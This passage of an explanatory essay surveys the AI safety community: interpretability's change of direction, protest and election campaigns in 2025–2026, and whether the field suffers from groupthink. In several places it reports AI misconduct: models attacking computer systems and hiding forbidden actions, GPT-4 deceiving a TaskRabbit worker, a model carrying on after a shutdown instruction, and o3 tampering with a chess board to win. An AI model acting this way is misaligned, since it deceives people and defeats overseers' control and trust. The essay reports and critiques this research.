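Jack Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. One is that developers may soon learn less from models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what they were "thinking" at the time. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors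 on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

### Herding or ordinary correction?

Herding means choosing a subject because others have chosen it, without judging the evidence independently. Researchers who all respond sensibly to the same results will also move in the same direction, so the growth and retreat of interpretability can't show on their own whether people were herding. People's reasons for entering and leaving the subject help to answer that.

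Some newcomers probably went into interpretability because others were doing so. Newcomers mostly chose from projects that a few mentors offered, and many had spent only a few months learning about the field. Interpretability also had enthusiastic teachers and a community ready to read the results. But it was reasonable to try, because nobody knew in 2020 how far the methods would go, and a few hundred researchers is a small number for a problem this important.

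The change at Google DeepMind looks much more like ordinary correction. The team compared a popular method with a simple one, published a result that made its own earlier work look less promising, and changed its plans. A team only following fashion would have had little reason to run that comparison. But the correction was slow. Casper had asked for this kind of test two years earlier, and the field changed direction only when a team at a leading company ran one.

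Anthropic's reasons are partly practical. It has models to release and incidents to explain, so it needs tools that work now. This is good for safety in the near term, but it also means a company's immediate needs influence what one of the largest interpretability teams studies. A university group might have more freedom to spend ten years on a theory, but less access to the models that make the problem urgent.

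The new approach could also lead to herding. The DeepMind post called on more researchers in industry and academia to adopt it, and many trainees will want to work on the same things as the teams that might hire them. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that judging interpretability by its performance on practical tasks will eventually crowd out attempts to understand models. Interpretability methods have to compete with methods that take fewer resources and look only at a model's inputs and outputs, so only work that wins that competition would survive, even if it explains very little. The critique also argues that tools for turning a model's internal activity into text can describe thoughts the model never had.

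A comment on the DeepMind post also argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that they would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. This is a good reason to keep some ambitious work going, but a weaker reason for most people to do it, because we forget the many scientists whose ambitious ideas led nowhere. The choice also depends on how soon very capable AI arrives. Someone who expects it in twenty years has time to fund several attempts at a complete theory, but someone who expects it in two can't wait for one.

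Not everyone followed DeepMind. An interpretability researcher at OpenAI published a defence of the ambitious approach, as a personal opinion and not necessarily the team's. One reader welcomed the idea of the two companies trying different things. Donors could help keep both approaches going, since they don't have a product to release. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call left room for this, because its two stated motivations were to make near-human-level AI agents safe and to find techniques that might still work on superintelligent systems.

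## What do advocacy groups add, and why do they divide the community?

Ania's friend from the BlueDot course joined a campaign group because he thought political will was scarcer than research. Forums, courses and fellowships produce research and train people, but they can't make a company or government act on the findings, which is what advocacy groups try to do. Some hold protests, brief legislators in private or collect signatures, and in 2026 a few spent tens of millions of dollars on elections. Many people in AI safety welcome this, but many others worry that it will undo years of quieter work.

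### Protests and local chapters

PauseAI is the best-known protest group. It wants a binding international treaty to pause the development of advanced general-purpose AI until people know how to keep such systems safe and under control. Two of its organizers, da Rui and Fournes, reported in mid-2026 that it had a presence in more than 15 countries, thousands of supporters and volunteers, and total funding of under $600,000 since 2023 (*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*). That funding comes to about $200,000 a year, roughly what the MATS Residency pays one senior researcher.

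PauseAI US is a separate organization with the same main demand. It says on its fundraising page that it doesn't need to win a treaty to do good, because most of its effect will probably come from making more moderate measures seem possible. This strategy is sensible, but it makes success hard to judge, because whenever a modest law passes, the group can believe it helped, whether or not it did.

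The British chapter has the clearest record. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the chapter's costs at about £100,000 a year. In August 2025 the chapter published an open letter, signed by 63 politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. DeepMind had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, DeepMind gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK hints that the letter helped. It may have, but the only evidence is the order of events, and DeepMind could have had other reasons.

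Events in Parliament are easier to trace. PauseAI UK proposed a debate on AI safety, sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Several MPs who had signed the letter spoke in the debate that December. Debates of this kind don't change the law, but this was a lot of attention from legislators for the cost of two or three salaries.

The chapter also helped organize a march past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies in February 2026. About 300 people came, making it the largest protest so far to focus only on the risks of AI. Half of them came with Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with AI's existing harms.

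PauseAI UK says attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and one of its scenarios ends with a million people marching on Westminster. At that rate, growing from 300 protesters to a million would take nearly 12 doublings, or until about the end of 2032. Many of PauseAI's supporters expect dangerous AI well before then. The plan therefore depends on a shock, such as a serious AI accident, that brings in huge numbers of people at once. Da Rui and Fournes accept this, and argue that a movement must already exist to make use of such a moment.

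American protests multiplied in 2026, but they were often small. Irreplaceable, a nonprofit founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unionists, launched in August and organized a walkout across 50 cities and campuses on 20 October. About two dozen people turned up at OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). If that turnout was typical, the whole walkout drew about 1,200 people. A month earlier, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported on a protest at a large software conference.

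Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has suggested that turnout is low because people who really understand AI safety tend not to like protesting.

Some activists have turned to tactics that are harder to ignore than a short protest. Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week in 2025, after a short PauseAI protest left him frustrated. In August 2026, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, and the occupation ended in arrests (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Stop AI, which wants a permanent ban and not just a pause, also uses civil disobedience, and its members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI doesn't allow its members to do anything illegal.

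### Briefings, letters and coalitions

ControlAI, a London nonprofit, mainly meets legislators to explain the risk of extinction from AI and ask them to support limits publicly. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Politicians who publicly back a position are easier to hold to it later, but backing it doesn't require them to vote against anyone's interests.

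The Future of Life Institute is best known for open letters. In March 2023 it asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading company stopped. In October 2025 it organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. These letters probably affected public discussion more than company policy. They made it much easier for scientists and politicians to say that AI might be catastrophic without sounding eccentric.

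One of the institute's founders, Anthony Aguirre, also helped start the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations on four continents. It wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its projects include coordinating policy, designing AI systems and persuading businesses to buy better ones. Such broad aims help so many organizations agree, but make it harder to tell whether the coalition has succeeded. PauseAI has instead chosen a single demand. Da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement can't rally behind a carefully hedged set of policies and needs one clear demand, even if that demand is only a means to an end.

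### How short of money are the grassroots groups?

*AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026), published in November 2026, is a roundup of grassroots organizations. The groups mostly wrote their own entries, and nobody independently checked their claims, so the roundup is better evidence of what the groups want to do than of what they have achieved. Vael Gates, who founded the advocacy group Humans in Control, considers grassroots work arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety, given its urgency and potential. Gates also thinks that a shortage of money makes groups too timid to try ambitious things, and that new money would be useful within weeks.

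The groups have little money. PauseAI said in mid-2026 that its money would run out in October. PauseAI UK had funding only until the end of June. Its appeal for help soon raised about £5,000, enough for 18 days. Coefficient Giving alone spends about 500 times as much on AI each year as PauseAI does.

An advocacy group with little money is underfunded only if another dollar would do more good there than elsewhere, which depends on whether its methods work at a larger scale. In an undated funding plan, PauseAI said that with €200,000 it would hire a social media director, a video creator and a web designer. These hires are cheap by the standards of AI research, and a donor who thinks public pressure matters at all could reasonably take the risk of funding them, while one who thinks protest does harm would be relieved that the group has so little money.

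### The money in the 2026 elections

Election groups have had no such trouble raising money. In August 2025 investors and AI executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with more than $100 million. Super PACs can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network opposes candidates who favour strict AI regulation.

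Public First Action, a nonprofit, was set up to support the other side. It is linked to three PACs, which separately back Democrats, Republicans and both parties. The nonprofit had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic eventually gave it $40 million. Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the contest largely mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic.

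Brad Carson, who founded Public First, expected to have less money but more support than his opponents. In NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, he said he would rather have $50 million and 85% of public sentiment than $100 million and 15%. In the end, groups on his side, which favour regulation, outspent the industry's groups on the elections by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage's *The AI factions* (2026). Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it had received no new donations in the third quarter of the year.

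Some of the $44.4 million came from Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, two groups that Gage calls AI populists. They think the main problem is who controls AI, not catastrophe, and they try to make taking the industry's money politically damaging. Guardrails Alliance draws on teachers' unions and AI industry workers. Before the vote, it said it would target candidates of both parties (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*).

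Neither side had much success in the primaries. In June, after 35 elections, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money. In New York, both sides fought over the same race, and Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future opposed, lost. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, won a state senate seat after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill.

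The general election on 3 November looked like a major victory for the safety groups. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026), written the day after the vote, said that the industry's groups had failed while the safety groups "won big". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First as calling the result a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

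Gage names the candidates in the notable races, and we can sort them by party. The table leaves out safe seats where the candidate backed by Leading the Future won.

| Group | What it did | Candidates | How many won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Backed Republicans | 3 | 0 |
| Leading the Future | Backed a Democrat | 1 | 1 |
| Public First | Backed Democrats | 4 | 4 |
| Public First | Backed Republicans | 5 | 1 |
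| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Opposed Republicans | 9 | 0 |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed a Democrat | 1 | 0 |

The table covers 21 people, two of whom, both Republicans, appear twice because one group backed them and another opposed them. Guessing that every Democrat would win and every Republican would lose would have been right for 19 of the 21. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

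The race in Florida's 25th district fits poorly with the idea of a safety triumph. Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance had opposed, is the result that the wave explains least well, but a single race is weak evidence.

The industry's groups have a similar problem with their record. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out that crypto and AI super PACs won every race where their candidate was already certain to win, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost.

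It is also unclear how much voters were thinking about AI. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Shakeel Hashim thinks AI didn't decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Both may be true, since a voter can weigh several major factors and the poll combined AI with data centers, which people often oppose because of household electricity bills.

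Voters had the most direct effect on data centers, going against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the new data center capacity planned in the US. If that happens, local residents worried about water and power may slow AI development more than everyone who has marched about extinction.

The elections could still matter a great deal for AI safety, because politicians act on what they think happened. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's money and to pass a bill early in 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who works on AI legislation, already argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the result is a mandate for guardrails and that her party can't wait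 until 2028 to deliver them. She has an obvious interest in reading the result that way.

### The case for working from the inside

For most of its history, AI safety relied on insiders who took jobs at AI companies, advised officials and wrote policy papers. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, from late 2025, lists some of the results. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to share information about their models. The UK set up its AI Security Institute and recruited good people from the leading companies. The EU's AI Act included testing and transparency rules that safety advocates had promoted.

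This kind of influence depends on trust. An official who invites a researcher to explain a technical question wants accurate answers from someone who won't embarrass her. If she starts to associate the subject with people chaining themselves to doors, she may stop inviting anyone. The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement risks linking reasonable organizations with "perceived crackpot protesters". He also expects simplistic slogans to take over such a movement and push it towards bad policies.

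Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, has a related worry. He thinks people who passionately oppose AI but badly misunderstand it would outnumber the safety researchers in any alliance. His example is data centers' water use, where the two groups disagree even about the facts. The October walkout in San Francisco gives his view some support. It was supposed to demand a freeze on AI development, but one of the signs read "Water For People, Not Data Centers".

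Some campaigners also worry that their message will drift. Katja Grace, an AI safety researcher, is planning a membership group called Firebell. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposes that people join by endorsing a simple statement, still to be worded, that calls AI an emergency and a grave danger to humanity. Members would then spread the message however they like, from talking to relatives at Thanksgiving to ringing bells outside AI companies, and Grace hopes the fixed statement will keep it consistent. PauseAI UK similarly argues that its name commits it to a particular demand, even when a vaguer one would be more popular.

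The argument for working from the inside instead of protesting is mostly based on predictions. Protest could plausibly make insiders lose their access, but critics have offered much less evidence that this has already happened. PauseAI UK, a protest group, got 63 politicians to sign its letter, which is some evidence that protest does not have this effect.

### The case for pressure from outside

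Supporters of public campaigning point out how quickly the insiders' gains disappeared. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of the AI Act. OpenAI had also broken its promise of computing power for its own safety researchers. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who used to work on environmental policy, compares trusting AI companies to trusting Exxon on climate change. He complains that some people in AI safety still divide the companies into good and bad, although all of them are in the same race.

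Da Rui and Fournes use an imaginary meeting to explain what they think is missing. An expert from ControlAI briefs a member of the European Parliament, who believes nearly all of it but does nothing. Acting would mean fighting a growing industry that her government wants to attract, and none of her constituents has ever written to her about AI. If hundreds of them had been writing for six months, it would have been politically possible for her to act on the same briefing.

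They say something close to this has happened. At PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. She is only one politician and was speaking to campaigners, and asking for more public support is also a polite way to decline. But her response fits how elected politicians generally behave.

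The letters don't have to be well written. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress politicians through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A thousand clumsy letters show numbers and commitment, and the expert can provide the argument.

Advocacy groups can draw on broad public support. NOTUS cites a Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it slowed development. Robert Wiblin, in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026), says large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue isn't yet extremely important to them. He believes politicians are very scared of public opinion, and especially of being blamed for a disaster they had been warned about, so he asks readers to tell their friends, post online and visit their representatives. 80,000 Hours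 spent years advising a small number of people about careers, and its decision to ask millions of people to write to politicians shows that the field has changed its mind about who can help.

The two methods can also support each other. Da Rui and Fournes list five conditions for a global pause and think PauseAI can help with three of them: a visible public mandate, political will in several major powers, and people prepared to turn a sudden crisis into action. The other two, agreement among elites that a pause is right and a technical plan that is ready to use, are mostly jobs for experts and for policy organizations such as ControlAI and MIRI. On this view, campaigners make it politically safe to sign a treaty that insiders have written.

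Someone like Leicht could accept all of this and still object, because the campaigners' reputation affects the insiders whether or not the two groups have agreed to divide the work. How soon dangerous AI arrives also matters. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the campaign to abolish the British slave trade, which combined work in Parliament with growing public support. But that campaign took 20 years to win its first law and about 30 more to end slavery. If advanced AI is only a few years away, a movement has to work much faster, and so does everyone else working on AI safety.

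### Radical tactics and violence

Protests that upset people can help or harm a cause. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the tactic, and the group said it had failed. But her organization concluded from its research that the protests made insulation a much bigger issue, and more moderate groups then won real changes in policy. Rogers thinks violence harms a cause and can bring down a whole movement.

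In late 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a threat allegedly made by someone who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned all violence. One member's alleged threat doesn't show that the group approved of it, but a group that asks its members to take personal risks has particular reason to watch for people who might threaten or use violence.

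Reports of attacks on AI executives in spring 2026 made this more urgent. A few months later, da Rui and Fournes described parts of the wider anti-AI scene as inflammatory and occasionally violent in tone, and said PauseAI would not ally with anyone it expected to foster violence. PauseAI UK says its commitment to non-violence is absolute, and it keeps its imagery positive.

These rules cover what a group does and whom it works with, but not everyone who hears its message. If campaigners tell enough people that a few companies are about to kill everybody, someone will probably conclude eventually that violence is justified. Researchers and executives who have said similar things for years create the same risk, so this isn't an argument against protest in particular. A well-run group may even reduce the risk by giving frightened people something legal to do and fellow members who might notice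 if one of them becomes dangerous.

### Would it matter if AI safety became a Democratic cause?

Many people in AI safety fear that the issue will become partisan, as climate change did in the United States. De Simone told Transformer that this must be avoided "at all costs", and PauseAI UK stays strictly non-partisan. Public First also built non-partisanship into its structure by funding both parties.

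The midterms made that harder. Most of the Republicans Public First backed lost, which left fewer Republicans in Congress whom it had helped elect. Tomorrow Together's leaders want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the AI industry. If they succeed, some Republicans may side with the industry just because Democrats oppose it.

*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), a LessWrong post from 30 November, argues that people have misunderstood how polarization works. It claims that a partisan who adopts a popular policy makes himself look better without making the policy look worse. Its examples include Trump's retreat on tariffs under heavy criticism from his opponents, and right-wing users who disliked Bernie Sanders but applauded when he opposed Flock surveillance cameras. On this view, safety groups should welcome loud support from Democrats and also fund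 outreach to the right.

The argument has some merit, but garrison chose examples that fit it. Climate change is a harder case, because concern about it was widespread and American politics still split over it. garrison also limits the claim to issues as popular and prominent as AI regulation has now become. Wiblin points out that most people don't yet rank AI near the top of their concerns, so the issue may not be prominent enough for voters to punish a Republican who opposes regulation.

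Some signs suggest that opinion on AI hasn't split along party lines so far. NOTUS reports a Pew poll in which Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about the growing use of AI. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes a backlash that unites people who agree on little else. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that anger over data centers helped Democrats in key races, so Republicans have a practical reason to take that anger seriously.

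Republican support will matter even after such a large Democratic victory. By Hashim's early count, Democrats could have 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and then President Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, including 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. Hashim thinks Trump is now more likely to sign a strong bill, because he hates losing and may blame the advisers who led him to this defeat. Garrison thinks it will be extremely hard to get him to do anything he believes would hurt the stock market.

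## Does the AI safety community suffer from groupthink?

People in AI safety argue openly about protests, jobs at AI companies and which research is worth doing. Critics suspect that these arguments hide agreement on more basic questions. Most of the community believes that AI could soon outdo people at nearly everything and that this could end in catastrophe, and many members learned both ideas from the same few writers. There is good evidence that the community is insular, but much less that its insularity has led to false beliefs.

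Groupthink is agreement that comes from social ties and deference instead of independent judgement of the evidence. Agreement alone doesn't show groupthink, because strong evidence can also lead people to agree, as it led geologists to agree that continents move. A critic who suspects groupthink has to show that people would have believed something else, or felt less sure, if they had judged the evidence for themselves.

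### How people come to think alike

Organizations can choose people who already agree with them. Effective altruists often prefer "value-aligned" colleagues, since people who share a goal spend less time arguing about it. An EA Forum post, *objections to value alignment between effective altruists*, grants that this is efficient but argues that it weakens feedback. Improving the world is so uncertain that anyone who tries will make mistakes, and colleagues who think alike are less likely to notice them. Another post, *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, claims that the term usually means commitment to a whole package of views, far more than wanting to do the most good.

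Some of this selection is just for convenience. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for Dovetail, a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger from the internet.

People also defer to prominent figures. This is often sensible, because nobody can check everything, and a newcomer with six months of reading should probably trust an expert over her own first impression. It becomes a problem when she repeats the expert's view as her own and a third person counts the two as independent opinions.

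In an information cascade, people set aside their own evidence because they can see what others concluded before them. Suppose researchers announce in turn whether a new method works. Each has run a small private test that gives the right answer two times in three. The first two say it works. The third researcher's test was negative, but two positive results outweigh one negative, so she says it works too. Everyone after her is in the same position, so a hundred people may endorse the method based on only two tests.

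The cascade is wrong one time in five. If the first two people disagree, their results cancel out and the next two start afresh (assuming that anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes with their own test). The cascade therefore begins with the first pair that agrees, and a pair is four times as likely to agree on the right answer (2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9) as on the wrong one (1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9). If the same hundred people had written down their results before talking, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

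Forums create some of the conditions for a cascade, because readers can see a post's score before they judge it. But people on forums also publish their reasons, which is a good defence. If the third researcher mentions that her own test failed, the fourth can take that into account.

### What a hundred opinions are worth

The cost of thinking alike can be expressed as a number of independent opinions. Suppose *n* people each estimate the same quantity, their errors are typically the same size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*. If each person's error has variance σ², the error of their average has variance

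σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* fully independent people would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Correlation between errors (*r*) | 100 people are worth | 1,000 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

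If the correlation between people's errors, *r*, is 0.3, a hundred people are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. Adding another 900 people like them makes almost no difference, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. One equally skilled outsider whose errors were unrelated to theirs would add a full independent opinion, if we weighted that person's estimate properly. So the field's rapid growth does little to make its consensus more reliable unless the newcomers make different mistakes.

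Nobody seems to have measured *r* for the AI safety community, and 0.3 is only an illustration. It would be hard to measure because *r* is the correlation between people's errors. Estimating it would require each person's private answers to many questions whose true answers later became known, but the community's most important beliefs are about things that haven't happened yet. A poll showing that people agree wouldn't be enough, since they may agree because they are right.

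### Who works with whom

Most of the evidence is about conditions that could raise *r*. In a 2024 study in the journal First Monday, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined the community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Their main conclusion, according to an abstract for a talk at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, is that several overlapping communities have merged into one. Ania's path fits their view that community-building and research support each other, since she learned the field's ideas on the forum that also published her work.

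This explains how shared beliefs could spread, but it doesn't show whether people hold them for bad reasons. Most academic fields also train, publish and hire their own members, and Ahmed and colleagues focused on one community, so their study can't show that AI safety is worse than other fields.

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. They recorded who had written papers together but not who had cited whom, so two researchers could cite each other often and still appear unconnected.

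Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety researchers or two ethics researchers, compared with about half if researchers had picked partners at random. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors in the network had a record that mixed safety and ethics. The published percentages are consistent only if everyone in the collaborations counted was labelled as either safety or ethics, so the calculation must either leave out the mixed authors or assign each of them to a side. Leaving them out would remove the people most likely to collaborate across the two fields. Assigning them to sides would be a less serious problem, especially as a safety researcher could count as mixed just for using an ethics keyword.

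They also call the links between safety and ethics researchers fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration arises because a few people have very many co-authors, whichever group they are in. Their better evidence is that chains of up to five co-authorships connect only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

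The divide is probably real, but it is weak evidence of groupthink on the forums. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, and most authors of safety papers at conferences seem to have no connection to the community's institutions. Roytburg and Miller also didn't compare safety and ethics with other pairs of neighbouring subjects, such as computer vision and robotics, whose researchers may mix just as little.

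*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 AI ethics papers with 1,780 AI safety papers. Ethics researchers wrote more about injustice and harms that have already happened, and safety researchers wrote more about risks that might come with greater capabilities. Both worried about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Agreement between two groups that rarely work together is better evidence for a concern than agreement within either group. But groups that don't talk also waste effort rediscovering each other's ideas, as happened in interpretability.

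Researchers can also make the same mistake because they were taught the same methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) presents explainable AI as a cautionary example. Researchers built tools on the assumption that explanations would help people work with AI, until experiments showed that explanations can make people rely too much on AI. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Those with a technical background collaborated less across disciplines and tended to value research on human subjects less. The true difference may be larger, because the team recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, which people with no interest in other disciplines would probably skip.

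### What insiders told an interviewer

*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, is based on another set of 17 interviews, held with people in AI safety between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer addressed independent thinking more directly by asking people to answer from their own understanding, without deferring to others, and finished by asking what mistakes the community had made.

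Eight of the 17 said the AI safety community was too insular. Two of these thought people in AI safety had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, and two wanted more contact with academia. Another two said that people with computing or mathematics backgrounds undervalued other disciplines, and two complained about jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Holly Elmore, the leader of PauseAI US, suspected that the insularity was deliberate and that rationalists wanted to keep out people they considered stupid.

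Four people said there was too little independent thought. Ole Jorgensen thought many people were deferring "when they don't even realize they're deferring". Alex Turner worried about "hero worship" of a few leading thinkers. Jamie Bernardi pointed out that AI safety now has a major voice in policy, so a mistake by those few could have much wider effects.

The same interviews turned up more disagreement than the interviewer had expected. Seven people broadly accepted the standard story, in which a misaligned AI takes over the world, but two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble today's language models, and four expected something quite different. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did more than almost anyone to start it. This suggests that people in the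 field can criticize its leaders.

The interviewer looked for people with diverse opinions, though, which partly explains this disagreement. Everyone interviewed took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the sample leaves out people who reject the field's basic premise. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many of the criticisms were about MIRI. The counts are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. The interviews are good evidence that insiders disagree about important things, but they can't show how common each view is.

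Daniel Filan, one of the interviewees, gave an example of a belief that may have spread through fashion. Many people had until recently expected the first generally intelligent system to resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, because that was the breakthrough everyone was excited about. When the excitement moved to language models, people expected those to develop into general intelligence instead. Filan wondered whether they were making the same mistake again. They may have been following the crowd, but sensible people would also have changed their minds when language models started to work. The idea that language models will develop into general intelligence looks much better now than it did in 2023.

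### Apes, language and scheming

The most detailed accusation of groupthink comes from researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming, meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

The ape research began promisingly. Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe to use 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". This looked like a new phrase, though she may just have signed "water" and "bird" separately. Researchers lived with their animals, noted the most impressive moments and rarely asked how often such combinations would occur by chance.

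Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for wild chimpanzees in Africa. But when he reviewed his recordings of every interaction between Nim and his trainers, he found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs they wanted. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange. Funding for ape language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

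Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has some of the same problems: too many anecdotes, too few control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and descriptions that credit models with human intentions. In one famous story, for example, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that he would solve a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

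Other experiments depend heavily on the story around them. In one, a model was told to solve a series of mathematics problems and then, partway through, to shut down. It sometimes carried on, which researchers described as resisting shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story. A model told to recommend one dessert might waver in the same way if it learns that another is better, and nobody would interpret that as a threat to humanity.

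They accept some of the results, including one study's finding that OpenAI's o3 often cheated when playing chess against a strong program. It tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, compared with only 8% for DeepSeek R1. But they object that the study also counted unexpected moves as possible hacking, when the model might just have played badly.

Their explanation for these problems is partly social. They write that a small, overlapping set of authors from a "tight-knit community" produced most of the papers, and that people worried about AI may be inclined to see danger in ambiguous results. This is plausible, but they don't count the overlap between authors or compare how insiders and outsiders interpret the same transcript. They call groupthink an "ever-present risk" rather than claiming to have found it.

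The comparison is also weaker now than it was in 2025. AI models improve every few months, unlike the chimpanzees' language skills, and models have since attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The people who warned about scheming seem to have been right about the danger, even if some of their early experiments didn't justify their confidence.

In both cases, insiders found the problems. Terrace had wanted ape language to be real, and the AI Security Institute is one of the largest employers in AI safety. *Lessons from a Chimp* is therefore an example of dissent that groupthink would be expected to suppress.

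### Speed, dissent and early warnings

Celia Ford brought many of these criticisms together in a late-2025 Transformer article on insularity. She argues that funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings may mistake groupthink for truth, that their ideas get too little scrutiny, and that too much research ends up in a few clusters. Her evidence is mostly interviews and examples, such as the rush into interpretability, so she makes a good case that this could happen but doesn't show how often it does.

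One of the many commenters on the Transformer article thought most of the criticism was a few years out of date. Before ChatGPT, training programmes recruited mainly among rationalists and effective altruists because those were the people who were interested, but BlueDot now advertises on LinkedIn. Another commenter pointed out that the UK's AI Security Institute had offered £15 million in grants to attract traditional academics and received twice as many good projects as it could fund. The same commenter said most MATS fellows publish at mainstream conferences.

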